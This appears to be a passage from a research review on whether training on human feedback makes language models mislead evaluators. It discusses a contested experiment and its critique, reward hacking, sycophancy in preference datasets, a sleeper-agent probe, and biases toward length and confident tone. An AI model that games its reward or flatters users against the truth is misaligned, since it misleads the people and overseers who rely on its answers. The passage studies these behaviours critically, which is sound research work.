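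This probe scored 99.3% at picking out the sleeper agent's faulty programs, on a scale where 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect separation. Wen and colleagues tried a similar method on their own programming model. They trained a small neural network to improve the method and reported the best result from many settings, which was hardly better than guessing. They conclude that a method that catches models trained to mislead may fail on models that mislead as a side effect of training.

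The two cases differ in another way that could explain the result. A sleeper agent changes its behavior when its trigger appears, so a probe may detect that change regardless of the quality of the code. The RLHF model has no such switch, and its activations may not mark a faulty program as faulty. The experiment doesn't show whether the model had an internal record of being wrong, since another method might find one that the probe missed. The claim that the model misleads people doesn't depend on it having such a record.

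### Limits of the design

Wen and colleagues list several limits of their experiment. They tested only competition-style programming and questions about long passages, not open-ended questions or ordinary software engineering. They asked evaluators only whether an output was right or wrong. Convincing mistakes might be less likely to pass if evaluators gave more detailed feedback, such as marking individual errors. They also did not vary the evaluators' skill.

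Wen and colleagues did not vary the time limit, which probably matters a great deal. Three minutes is too short to read a passage of nearly 4,000 words, and the evaluators were already wrong on more than 40% of the starting model's answers. Wen and colleagues argue that these conditions are realistic because much human feedback comes from untrained, anonymous people who spend a minute or so on each judgement. That describes votes on a public website fairly, but it fits less well where a developer pays specialists to check answers. We can't tell from the experiment how much of the effect would remain if evaluators had an hour with the passage.

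Evaluators may also do better when someone argues the other side. In Khan and colleagues' experiments, a model was assigned a right or wrong answer to a question about a story and argued for it to a judge who couldn't see the story. When the researchers generated several arguments and kept the most persuasive, GPT-4 Turbo judged less accurately, because the selection helped wrong arguments more than right ones. When two models argued for opposite answers, more persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate. Human judges also did better with two sides, choosing the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 78% when they heard from one model. These models were told to argue for their answers, so the results aren't evidence of an unintended effect. But Wen and colleagues' evaluators always heard a single argument, as most people do when they ask a chatbot a question.

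## The re-examination of the evaluator experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll originally wanted to extend the experiment by replacing human feedback with feedback from models. They began by repeating the training on the reading task with the general reward model. Reward rose while accuracy fell slightly, much as Wen and colleagues had found. But the trained model gave the same letter in about 98% of its answers, A in some runs and B in others. The starting model that Wen and colleagues had released also answered B 88.5% of the time, which they hadn't known.

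A model that can work out the answers has no reason to favour one letter, so the critics went through the code. They posted their findings in December 2025 and published them in the ICLR 2026 blog track. They accept that optimising for human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead people, and that this has happened in products trained on user feedback. But they doubt that we can learn much from this experiment about ordinary training on annotator feedback.

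### What the models could see

The training code cut the passages from an average of about 5,000 tokens to about 480, so the model usually received only the first tenth of the story. Llama 2 can take in at most 4,096 tokens, so some cutting was necessary, but the model could have taken in 8.5 times as much text as the code allowed.

To find out how much this mattered, Chandna and colleagues gave GPT-4o the full passage, the shortened one, the question and both options. GPT-4o first answered using the full passage and was right on 95% of the training questions and 92% of the validation questions. It then judged whether the shortened passage was enough to settle the answer unambiguously, and found it insufficient for 88.6% of the training questions and 86.4% of the validation questions.

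A model that guessed on these questions and answered all the others correctly would get about 56% right. The highest achievable accuracy may be somewhat higher, since the opening of a story can make one option more likely without determining the answer. But the model started at about 52%, so its accuracy had little room to improve.

The reward model had even less information, because it received only the question, the two options, and the model's answer and argument, with none of the story. If the same question were asked about two stories, one in which A was right and one in which B was right, the reward model would give the same argument for A the same score in both cases. Its score could reflect how plausible an option sounded and how well the argument read, but not what happened in the story.

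Switching from A to B brought no reliable gain in reward, because neither model could usually tell which answer was right. Adding a quotation or arguing consistently for one side could raise the score across many questions, so the model could settle on one letter and improve its arguments for it. This is close to the case in Shapira and colleagues' theory where training favours persuasion most, because the model has no right answer to give.

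The missing text may also explain some of the invented quotations. A model that has seen only the opening of a story can't quote a later passage that answers the question, and a reward model without the story can't distinguish real quotations from fake ones. The task-specific reward model learned from people who hadn't read the stories either, but they had software that marked genuine quotations, and some of them saw arguments for both options. The reward model had neither aid, so if those people trusted arguments with verified quotations, it could have learned to reward quotations, genuine or not.

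Chandna and colleagues write that the original paper never mentions these features of the set-up. This is slightly unfair, because a table in the original paper's appendix lists the inputs to the task-specific reward model and does not include the story. But the table also omits the story from the inputs to the model being trained, which did see part of it, so readers could easily assume the story was left out for brevity.

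One result doesn't fit neatly with the idea that the model could learn only to persuade. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the reading model only for choosing the right option, its accuracy rose. They don't report whether that run used the same shortened passages. If it did, the model must have found some useful clues in the opening of the story or the wording of the options, and leaving the story out of the reward model's input did more harm than shortening it for the trained model.

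### The corrected run

Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full text of the story. To fit the longer input, they replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which has 8 billion parameters and a limit of 128,000 tokens. They also changed the prompts so that the model reasoned before answering, instead of naming its answer first and justifying it afterwards.

With these changes, accuracy rose from 49% before training to 72% after, and the model no longer answered almost everything with the same letter. The reward rose too. The critics' training curve shows an even larger gain, from 36% to 70%, but part of that came from learning the format, since early in training the model sometimes ran out of space before it reached an answer. Guessing would have scored 50%, so only the gain above that, about 20 points, reflects better reading.

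This is good evidence that training on a reward model built from human preferences can make a model more accurate when the reward model has the information to check its answers. It doesn't test training on the approval of hurried evaluators, because the reward model was more like a careful reader than like someone with three minutes. The reward model had the whole story, and the new prompt included instructions to give wrong answers low scores and to give high scores only when both the answer and the argument were correct. The prompt also described a checker that marks quotations as verified if they match the story word for word, and included an instruction not to trust unverified quotations.

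The corrected run also does not show whether the remaining wrong answers became more convincing. Chandna and colleagues argue that a model generally has to fool the reward model before it can fool people, and they report no sign of this after they fixed the faults. But accuracy and persuasiveness can rise together, as they did in the earlier worked example of a fallible evaluator.

In the original run, Wen and colleagues found that the false positive rate with the general reward rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. If the wrong answers in the corrected run had become as convincing, evaluators would have accepted about 24 wrong answers per 100 questions before training (51 wrong answers × 46.7%) and about 20 afterwards (28 × 70.2%). The total would have fallen even though each wrong answer was about 50% more likely to fool them. A user would probably prefer the trained model, but a developer who relied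 on people to find its remaining errors would have a harder job. We can't tell from accuracy figures alone whether the wrong answers did become more convincing.

### The run that put the faults back

Because the corrected run differed from the original in several ways, Chandna and colleagues ran a third version. They kept Llama 3.1 and the new prompts, but shortened the passages again and hid the story from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance.

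| Model and prompts | Story shortened or missing | Whole story |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, original prompts | Reward up, accuracy from about 52% to 50% | Not run |
| Llama 3.1, new prompts | Reward up, accuracy near 50% | Reward up, accuracy from 49% to 72% |

The critics define reward hacking in this comparison as rising reward with *falling* accuracy, and by that definition the third run showed none. This conflicts with their conclusion elsewhere that the reward hacking in the original was "entirely due to" the missing information. The third run had both faults, so if it showed no reward hacking, the faults alone were not enough to cause it, and either the newer model or the new prompts must have removed it.

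Wen and colleagues use a looser definition, which doesn't require correctness to fall. They hypothesize that the reward improves a good deal while correctness does not, and that human approval may rise along with the reward. The critics say the reward rose in each of their runs. Accuracy hardly improved in the third run, so that run fits the first part of the hypothesis.

The looser definition strengthens the critics' main point. The third run and the corrected run used the same model and prompts, but differed in how much of the story the two models saw. Training raised accuracy by 23 points when the models had the story, but raised little besides the reward when they didn't. This is fairly direct evidence that the missing information kept accuracy from rising.

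Under the looser definition, the reward hacking hadn't gone away, which also undermines another argument by Chandna and colleagues. They assume it had gone, and say the original result is fragile whichever change removed it. If it was the newer model, the result may not hold for other models, and if it was the new prompts, the result doesn't hold when the prompts are slightly more realistic.

The difference between falling and flat accuracy is very small. The original fall was about two points, and on a test of 1,000 questions, chance alone would typically shift the difference between two such scores by about that much. A model that almost always answers B is also right about as often as B is the right option, so switching its usual answer from one letter to the other can change its score without any change in how well it reads. I wouldn't use those two points as evidence for either side.

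Rising reward with flat accuracy also doesn't prove that the model became more persuasive. Some of the increase in the third run may have come from the model learning to finish its answers in the right format. Testing whether its arguments had become more convincing would require human evaluators, and the critics didn't use any.

They also tested only one of the three original settings. They expect the task-specific reward to have the same problem, because that reward model never saw the story even during training. This inference is reasonable but untested. The empty cell in the table also matters, because Llama 2 could have read much more than the first tenth of each passage, though not every passage in full. A run with longer excerpts would have changed fewer things at once. The critics had limited computing power for such tests. Each run with full stories needed eight A100 graphics processors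 for about three days, and they could do only one run at a time.

### The programming task

The faults in the programming task were milder. The code limited each problem description to 384 tokens, and Chandna and colleagues found that about 30% of the descriptions were too long to fit, though they give the figure as about 35% in their summary. The model's programs had the same limit, which is too short for some of the sample solutions.

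Either limit could have made programs harder to read. A model that loses reward when its program gets cut off may learn to write dense code without separate helper functions. A model that receives a problem with the end cut off may add branches for cases that the missing text might mention. Both effects would fit the higher complexity that Wen and colleagues measured, even if the model had learned nothing about evaluators.

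But the critics would be "somewhat surprised" if these limits accounted for most of the effect. About two-thirds of the problems fitted in full. When the critics ran the released starting model, it solved 35% of the test problems, in line with the original figures. Unlike the reading model, it had real ability that training could have improved.

The control run also suggests that the length limits aren't the main explanation. When Wen and colleagues rewarded only fully correct programs, the false positive rate rose much less. That run probably had the same length limits, and if so, they can't explain why the two rewards led to different results. The weakness of the two-test reward is a simpler explanation.

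### The reply from Wen and colleagues

The December 2025 version of the critique included a reply from Wen and colleagues, who stand by their claim. They describe their work as a model organism, meaning a model that researchers give a known flaw to study its effects. The flaw was meant to be in the supervision, which they made artificially flawed for the programming task and left to real, imperfect human judgements for the reading task.

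They distinguish between intending a flawed reward and intending deception. They didn't tell the model to deceive anyone, train it on deceptive examples or write a reward for deceiving people. They argue that if an exploitable reward were enough to make the result intentional, then the results of training on any human preference model, or on automatic scores such as ROUGE, would be intentional too. They also see a considerable gap between the flaws in the rewards and the ways the models fooled people. For example, the reading reward lacked information, but the model fooled people with selective evidence and persuasive arguments. They call intent a spectrum and accept that people may disagree about where to draw the line.

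They make two points about realism. First, cutting off long inputs is common in popular reinforcement learning software, including the TRLX library they used. Leading laboratories may have enough computing power to train on long texts, but many other companies may not. Second, they withheld the story from the task-specific reward model because real raters with little time can't check a long article for every answer. Earlier experiments on the same stories had also used judges who couldn't read them, and they did not aim to put the judge at an unfair disadvantage. They add that it is useful to learn how details such as truncation affect whether people are deceived.

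The reply's best point is about raters. Someone who asks a chatbot about a long report often hasn't read it, and will rate the answer on how it sounds. A reward model given the full text is also unrealistic, so the corrected run doesn't represent ordinary feedback any better in this respect.

But a rater with little time still has more information than a reward model that isn't given the story. Wen and colleagues' evaluators had three minutes with the passage and judged the starting model's answers correctly 57–59% of the time, which is modest but better than guessing. The researchers compared the programming reward with evaluators' judgements but report no similar check for the reading rewards, whose resemblance to human raters is most in doubt.

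The defence of truncation is weaker. Raters' lack of time is no reason to hide the story from the model that has to answer. A small company might well make this mistake, because software can shorten inputs without anyone noticing, but a developer who found that the model could see only a tenth of each document would fix it or drop the task. Wen and colleagues didn't know that the model gave the same letter so often, which suggests that at least some of what happened in training was unintended.

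The argument over intent also conflates two claims. The misleading behaviour was probably unintended, since nobody asked for it and a mistake in the code is not deliberate. But the original paper also attributed the behaviour to "standard, innocuous practices", which does not follow from its being unintended. Anyone who wants to know what ordinary RLHF does needs to know whether this second claim is true.

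### Which findings stand

Chandna and colleagues didn't dispute the evaluators' decisions, and the evaluators did accept the trained reading model's wrong answers much more often. The critique makes this more striking in one respect, because the evaluators had the passage in front of them and the reward model didn't. Arguments that developed because the reward model scored them highly also fooled people who could have looked up the answer. So the experiment still shows that training can make a model more convincing without making it more correct, at least when the reward comes from a judge that can't check the facts and the model often can't find them.

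The reading task does not support the conclusion that the effect arose under a standard pipeline. Nor does it support the conclusion that RLHF does little for correctness on this kind of question, since accuracy rose by 23 points when both models could read the story. The rise of about 24 points in the false positive rate is also a poor estimate of what a developer with working code should expect. I think the critics are probably right that the faults greatly inflated such figures, but nobody has measured by how much.

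The programming result is better supported, but it is less informative about human feedback because the reward came from automatic tests. It is good evidence that optimising against a weak check can produce errors that people miss when they use similar checks.

### A test that could settle it

The most useful rerun would give the trained model the whole story every time and vary only whether the reward model sees all of it, as much as a person could read in three minutes, or none. Nobody has tried the middle option, which is closest to how a hurried rater works, and nobody has combined a fully informed model with a poorly informed reward model. Using the same model and prompts throughout, and repeating each run a few times, would avoid the main ambiguities in the critics' comparison.

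People would then judge answers from before and after training without knowing which was which, and some would have no time limit. The key measure would again be the false positive rate on questions that the model got wrong both times. With 400 such questions and one judgement of each answer, the difference between the two rates would typically vary by about 3.5 points by chance, so a 10-point rise would be fairly clear. Since the right answers are already known, the researchers could pick out these questions before paying anyone to judge the answers.

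If wrong answers became more convincing even when the reward model was given the whole story, fixing the faults in the original experiment would not remove the problem, and careful developers would have reason to worry. If this happened only when the reward model was given little or none of the story, the obvious remedy would be to give raters and reward models better access to the source. If it happened in none of the runs, the original effect on the reading task probably depended on a model that was given too little of the story to answer the question.

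## Whether human ratings favour agreement over truth

Wen and colleagues and their critics built their rewards for an experiment. The comparisons between responses that developers collect for training are more direct evidence of what people reward, because researchers can check whether raters chose the response that agreed with the user. Raters favour agreement in some of these datasets, but much of this is agreement with users who are right.

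### What predicted raters' choices

An early analysis came from Anthropic. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, took 15,000 pairs of responses from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, the human comparisons that the company had released in 2022. GPT-4 compared the responses in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more polite or closer to the user's views. The researchers then fitted a formula much like the Bradley–Terry rule:

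P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃))

Each φ is 1 if response A has more of a feature, −1 if B has more and 0 if they are equal, and each α is the weight of that feature in raters' choices. The formula correctly predicted 71.3% of choices in pairs it had not been fitted to, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data.

Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the best predictors of a rater's choice. Truthfulness also made a response more likely to be chosen. But no single feature changed that probability by more than about six percentage points, so between two otherwise equal responses, raters would choose the one closer to the user's views at most about 56% of the time.

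That feature also covers behaviour that isn't sycophantic. GPT-4 labelled which response agreed better with the user's "preferences, biases, and beliefs", and a good answer should respect some preferences, such as those of a vegetarian who asks for dinner ideas. The formula holds truthfulness constant, but this helps only to the extent that GPT-4's judgements of truthfulness were accurate.

### Convincing falsehoods against corrections

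Sharma and colleagues also tested directly whether people would choose a falsehood over a correction. They collected 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that the sun is yellow when viewed from space, and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. They sorted the misconceptions into eight levels of difficulty by the probability Claude 2 assigned to each being true.

The reward model used to train Claude 2 preferred a sycophantic response to a bare correction ("I don't think that's right") 95% of the time. This comparison isn't very informative, because the sycophantic response was a full paragraph and the correction was a single sentence. When the correction explained why the user was wrong, the reward model usually preferred it, but at the highest difficulty level it still preferred the sycophantic response 45% of the time.

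Five crowdworkers then compared the sycophantic response with the explained correction for each misconception, making 1,330 judgements in all. They had not written the prompts and were not allowed to look anything up. They usually chose the correction, but less often as the misconceptions got harder.

The sycophantic responses were unusually persuasive because the researchers had instructed a model to deceive people subtly, generated 4,096 attempts for each misconception, and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. The experiment therefore shows how well raters resist skilled deception, not how often they meet it in ordinary rating work. Some of the hardest "misconceptions" are also debatable, including the claim that processed and junk food has made human diets worse, so a rater who sided with the user on that one wasn't clearly wrong.

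### Mixed results from optimisation

Sharma and colleagues found that optimising for raters' preferences had mixed effects on sycophancy. During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 increasingly adjusted its feedback on arguments to suit the user's opinion of them, and became more likely to repeat a user's mistake about who had written a poem. But when the researchers used the same reward model for best-of-N selection on another model's responses, the selected responses repeated such mistakes less often and agreed less often with wrong answers that the user suggested.

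The two starting models differed, so the results are less contradictory than they look. Earlier training also contributed to Claude 2's sycophancy, which was already present when its reinforcement learning began.

Selection could reduce sycophancy but still leave much of it. In one test, the researchers used the reward model to choose among 4,096 responses from the model told to deceive. For about a quarter of the hardest misconceptions, none of the responses corrected the user, but the reward model's top choice failed to correct the user on about three-quarters. So on roughly half of them, it ranked a misleading response above every truthful one.

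### Separating warranted from unwarranted agreement

In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta count agreement as sycophantic only when the user's claim calls for correction, qualification or resistance. In one of their examples, a landlord has ignored black mould for months and the tenant's daughter has fallen ill. The tenant plans to open several accounts and wreck the landlord's ratings. It is appropriate for a model to sympathise with the family, but not to endorse the fake reviews.

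They applied this definition to HH-RLHF, votes from Chatbot Arena, and Community Alignment. In Community Alignment, annotators in five countries chose among four responses, and the researchers split these choices into pairs. They used a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, to judge whether each user's claims were valid and to place each response on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation.

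Their main measure, the margin, is the share of pairs in which the preferred response was more agreeable minus the share in which it was less agreeable. For example, if the preferred response is more agreeable in four out of ten pairs, less agreeable in three and equally agreeable in three, the margin is 40% − 30%, or +10 points.

The same margin could come from ten pairs in which the more agreeable response wins once and ties nine times. In the first case, raters chose agreement in four of the seven pairs where they had a choice, and in the second they chose it in the only such pair. A small margin can therefore mean that raters hardly care about agreement, or that they seldom had to choose. The last column of the table leaves out the ties.

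| Dataset | Preferred response more agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable | Margin | More agreeable, ties left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | 52% |

HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena are equally tilted towards agreement once the ties are gone. Community Alignment remains much closer to even.

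Bhattacharjee and colleagues argue that these results weaken the simple account that raters teach models to flatter, because the margins are small and often largest where agreement is appropriate. For unwarranted agreement alone, the margins fall to +2.3 points in HH-RLHF, +2.0 in Chatbot Arena and +0.1 in Community Alignment.

But 80–87% of these comparisons are ties. As in Shapira and colleagues' analysis, the pairs that matter are the mixed ones, here those in which exactly one response agreed when it shouldn't have.

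| Dataset | Only the preferred response agreed wrongly | Only the rejected response did | Wrongful agreement won |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 8.8% | 6.4% | 58% |
| Chatbot Arena | 10.9% | 8.8% | 55% |
| Community Alignment | 6.6% | 6.5% | 50% |

So when HH-RLHF's raters had to choose, they picked the response with the unwarranted agreement 58% of the time. Both this figure and Chatbot Arena's 55% are based on about 2,500 pairs or more, so chance is unlikely to explain them. The bias is modest, but much more noticeable than a two-point gap suggests.

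The apparent preference for agreement may reflect other differences between the paired responses, such as length, warmth and general quality. In Chatbot Arena, the two responses also usually come from different models. Sharma and colleagues adjusted for many such features but did not separate warranted from unwarranted agreement. The Meta researchers separated the two but did not adjust for other features. An analysis that did both would be more convincing than either study.

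Errors by the grading model could shift these percentages in the other direction, since random mislabelling pulls them towards 50%. Two other grading models matched the first model's labels for unwarranted agreement only 71% and 78% of the time. The overall margin for agreeableness was still positive in every dataset with all three models.

Raters also disliked responses that contradicted them, or someone else, without good reason. In Chatbot Arena, when exactly one response wrongly challenged a valid claim, that response won about 26% of the time. Voters penalised needless contradiction more than they rewarded unwarranted agreement, so part of the overall margin reflects good judgement.

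### Where the user is wrong

The averages conceal large differences between kinds of claim. This table gives the margin, in percentage points, for four of them.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, about morals or relationships | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |
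| Contested, about the nature of AI | +11.1 | +12.1 | −3.2 |

HH-RLHF's raters favoured agreement much less on invalid moral claims than on valid factual ones, which is the desirable pattern, but Chatbot Arena's voters favoured it more on the invalid moral claims. In Community Alignment, the preferred response to an invalid moral claim showed slightly less agreement than the alternatives.

The +23.4 margin is large but may be imprecise. Bhattacharjee and colleagues say only that each group has more than 100 comparisons, and with 100, chance alone would typically shift the margin by about eight points. The margin also varied with the user's attitude. When Chatbot Arena users made an invalid claim but seemed open to correction, it was −3.5, so these voters didn't reward agreement with every mistake.

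The preference for pleasing responses is similarly small for advice. In *ELEPHANT*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared preferred and rejected responses to 1,445 requests for advice from the PRISM, UltraFeedback and LMSys datasets. About 38% of the preferred responses validated the user's feelings or perspective, compared with 33% of the rejected ones, and 58% avoided clear guidance, compared with 54%. In 10,000 pairs from HH-RLHF, the differences were one percentage point for validation and six for avoiding clear guidance.

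*Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports the earlier version of this analysis, which used 1,404 requests, most of them from PRISM. Only 99 came from UltraFeedback, whose ratings come from a language model rather than people.

Cheng and colleagues found no significant preference among raters for responses that accept the user's framing of a problem. Yet the eleven models they tested accepted the framing in 88% of general advice requests, compared with 60% for people answering the same requests. If raters don't favour this tendency, their choices are unlikely to have created it, though they may have done little to remove it. Validation is often kind and appropriate, and these comparisons don't separate those cases from harmful ones.

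### Who rates, and what they are asked

The three datasets in the Meta analysis differ in who the raters were and what they had to do. Chatbot Arena's voters are users who judge answers to their own questions, usually by personal preference. HH-RLHF's crowdworkers chose the more helpful response as if they had written the request. Community Alignment was designed to study differences in values, which may have made its annotators think harder about what a good response should do.

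Shapira and colleagues conjecture that people who rate answers to their own prompts produce a more sycophantic reward. The results for invalid moral claims fit this idea, with by far the largest margin in Chatbot Arena, but the overall results don't, since HH-RLHF shows at least as strong a preference for unwarranted agreement as Chatbot Arena. However, HH-RLHF's raters were in a sense asked to take the user's side, which makes it hard to test the conjecture by comparing the two datasets.

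The prompts also differ. Chatbot Arena has more invalid claims than HH-RLHF and more users who seem closed to disagreement, while Community Alignment has more prompts about morals and how users see themselves. Community Alignment still shows the bias in some cases. Its American annotators had a margin of +10.1 on invalid factual claims, though this rests on only about 125 choices. Their margin was −14.2 on contested claims that users made about themselves.

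To separate these causes, researchers could show the same pairs of responses to raters who wrote the prompt and raters who did not. Within each group, some would be asked to choose the response they liked better and others the more accurate one, with or without permission to look things up. If prompt writers chose unwarranted agreement more often than the other raters did, using independent raters would be a partial remedy. If the instructions mattered more, developers could keep the same raters and change the instructions.

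### Whether a weak bias matters once it is optimised

If raters choose unwarranted agreement 58% of the time, and every such pair is equally close, the Bradley–Terry rule gives a reward gap of about 0.32. By Shapira and colleagues' formula, optimisation would then raise a model's rate of wrong agreement from 30% to about 45% with β at 2, and to about 60% with β at 4. With Chatbot Arena's 55%, the rate would rise to about 40% and 50% respectively. With Community Alignment's near-even split, it would barely change.

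In theory, a bias too small to notice in any one choice can therefore have a substantial effect. But real pairs are not equally close, and the percentages above don't show how the bias is spread across prompts. On many prompts, raters may favour correction.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that a small bias grew during real training, though they used automated judges rather than human ratings. They had Claude write grading rules for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The rule for social harmony favoured responses that avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong. For each value, they then trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model by reinforcement learning, once with rules that emphasised the value and once with rules that emphasised its opposite.

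After 1,000 steps, the models trained to show these values wrongly agreed on 39.88% of test messages and the others on 36.93%, a gap of 2.95 points. The gap had been 0.34 points after 10 steps and 1.66 after 500, so it was still growing when training stopped. All 20 values produced gaps in the same direction, but the researchers had picked them because they seemed likely to favour sycophancy. Twenty values picked at random produced gaps in both directions. The experiment shows that optimisation can amplify an unintended bias, but not how often ordinary grading rules contain one.

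Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train any model on the human comparisons they analysed. A direct test would start with two copies of HH-RLHF, one with the choice reversed in the 8.8% of pairs where only the preferred response agreed wrongly. Researchers would train a reward model on each copy and optimise the same language model against each. If the resulting models were about equally sycophantic, the bias in the ratings would matter little in practice. If the reversed choices made the model much less sycophantic, correcting a small share of the data could be worth the expense.

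Such a test should include prompts with information about the user, which many products now supply. Across 14 finished models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that adding a one-paragraph profile of the user before the message raised unwarranted agreement by an average of 7 points, and by 21 points in GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else had almost no effect. The users were invented and their messages were written to elicit unwarranted agreement, so the effect is probably smaller in ordinary use. But raters can't penalise it if they see only the message without the profile.

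## Whether length, polish and confidence pass for correctness

A model can win undeserved approval by writing at length, formatting an answer neatly or sounding sure of itself, even without agreeing with anyone. These features sometimes accompany better answers, so raters and reward models can't simply learn to ignore them.

### Assertive answers and missed errors

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tests whether people notice fewer errors in assertive text. Five models summarised news articles, wrote product descriptions and explained how to do things. A hidden instruction told the models to sound assertive and persuasive in some outputs, and cautious and uncertain in others. Crowdworkers marked factual errors and could check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers then carefully checked 300 of the outputs themselves. The table leaves out refusals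 to answer.

| Tone | Crowdworkers found a factual error | Researchers found a factual error |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers reported errors about a fifth as often as the researchers did in ordinary outputs, and less than a tenth as often in assertive ones. The researchers' figures are rough because they judged only 300 outputs across five styles (some varied the complexity of the language instead of the tone), or about 60 per style. The difference between 20.3% and 24.6% is therefore only two or three outputs. But the crowdworkers judged several times as many outputs, and of the three tones in the table, they reported the fewest errors in the assertive one, where the researchers found the most. The cautious outputs may really have contained fewer errors, since they tended to be shorter and make fewer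 claims.

A single overall rating also gives factual errors little weight. In another experiment, one group of crowdworkers marked ten kinds of error in 900 outputs, and a different group scored the outputs from 1 to 5. Refusals lowered the score most, and factual errors lowered it much less. Assertive outputs tended to get higher scores (a correlation of 0.68), though good answers may also sound more assertive.

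There is little evidence on the effect of the training itself. Llama 2, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command models at the same quality score. Hosking and colleagues call this finding preliminary. The models differed in many ways besides RLHF, and Cohere had also fine-tuned Command on preference scores.

### How much of the gain was length

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) examined how much of RLHF's success came from longer answers. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three sets of preferences: human comparisons of WebGPT's answers, upvotes on Stack Exchange, and synthetic pairs of chat responses. They compared the reward for responses of similar length before and after training, then repeated the training with a reward based only on how close a response came to a target length.

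| | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | Synthetic chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens before RLHF | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens after RLHF | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Wins against the SFT model, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Wins against the SFT model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

The length-only reward did about as well as the learned one on all three. It did more than encourage padding, since choosing the longest of eight SFT responses won only 48% of comparisons on WebGPT. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty for drifting from the SFT model discouraged repetition, so the model added description instead.

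These wins don't measure correctness. OpenAI's models picked the winners in place of human judges, and they may favour long answers too. The experiment does show that a model trained on a reward that ignores content can gain as much approval as one trained on a reward learned from preferences.

Raters only partly explain the reward model's bias toward longer answers. On WebGPT, they chose the longer answer 55.7% of the time, but the reward model's scores for different answers to the same question had a 0.72 correlation with length, so training had turned a slight preference into a strong bias. Balancing the data so that length no longer helped cut the reward model's accuracy in predicting raters' choices from 61.5% to 52.6%, so it had learned little besides length. Balancing worked much better on Stack Exchange, where the resulting model wrote shorter answers than the SFT model and won 57%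 of comparisons with the ordinary RLHF model.

### Newer reward models and leaderboards

By 2026, developers had tried to remove the length bias, and some had overcorrected. Fein and colleagues had their five reward models choose between a wrong answer to a school maths problem and a right one, which was either concise or padded to more than twice the length. The older DeBERTa model picked the right answer more often when it was padded. Several newer models picked it less often when it was padded, which means they sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long right one. Rewarding length is not always a mistake because, as Lamparth and colleagues point out, extra words can carry information.

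The preference for confidence was more consistent. Fein and colleagues began some answers with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". When both answers were wrong, all five reward models scored the unhedged one higher, though the hedged one is less misleading. When only the right answer was hedged, the reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%.

This bias was easier to fix than the bias towards agreement. Deleting one direction from each reward model's internal activations reduced the bias in all five models, and average accuracy on a general benchmark stayed at 70.1%. But the researchers tested only reward models and did not train a language model on the original or corrected rewards.

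Public leaderboards have the same problem when they rank models by people's votes. In August 2024, LMSYS (2024), the group behind Chatbot Arena, introduced an adjustment for style. The site, now called Arena, ranks models with the Bradley–Terry rule, and the adjustment adds style to it:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(A's score − B's score + c × d))

Here d is the difference between the two responses in a feature such as length, and c is the weight that best fits the votes. The site fits separate weights for length and for the numbers of headers, lists and bold phrases. A model's score then estimates how often it would win if its opponent wrote in the same style. On hard prompts, the adjustment moved Claude 3.5 Sonnet into a tie for first place and Llama 3.1 405B up to third.

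LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extended the method to emoji and emotional tone, and Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a leaderboard that also adjusts for loading time. But an adjusted score still measures preference, and a voter who misses a factual error will miss it in plain text too. The adjustment can also be unfair to a model whose answers are longer because they are more complete. It changes only the ranking, so the bias remains in the raw votes, which developers may use for training.

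### What a biased rating implies

A bias in ratings means training could make a model more convincing, but its answers could still become more correct. Going by Hosking and colleagues' figures, raters seem to catch roughly 21% of errors in plain answers and 9% in assertive ones. If training made a model assertive but also cut its errors from 20 per 100 answers to 15, raters would miss about 14 of them, down from 16.

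A model can usually sound more confident without changing its answer, so rewarding a confident tone need not make it less correct. But when the model doesn't know the answer, a reward that penalises hedging favours guessing over saying so, as does a reward that only scores answers as right or wrong.

Researchers could separate the effects of style and correctness by rewriting answers from before and after feedback training in the same plain style, without changing any claims. Raters would judge both the originals and the rewrites, and experts would check whether the answers given after training were more correct. Any rise in approval that disappeared in the rewrites would be due to style.

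### Accuracy and calibration can move apart

Calibration is the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. Suppose a model answers 50 questions with 90% confidence and gets 45 right, and answers another 50 with 60% confidence and gets 30 right. It is perfectly calibrated and gets 75 answers right in total. After training, it answers all 100 with 95% confidence and gets 80 right. It is now more accurate, but its confidence is 15 points too high. Someone who accepts only answers given with at least 90% confidence would have accepted 50 answers before training, 5 of them wrong, and would now accept all 100, 20 of them wrong.

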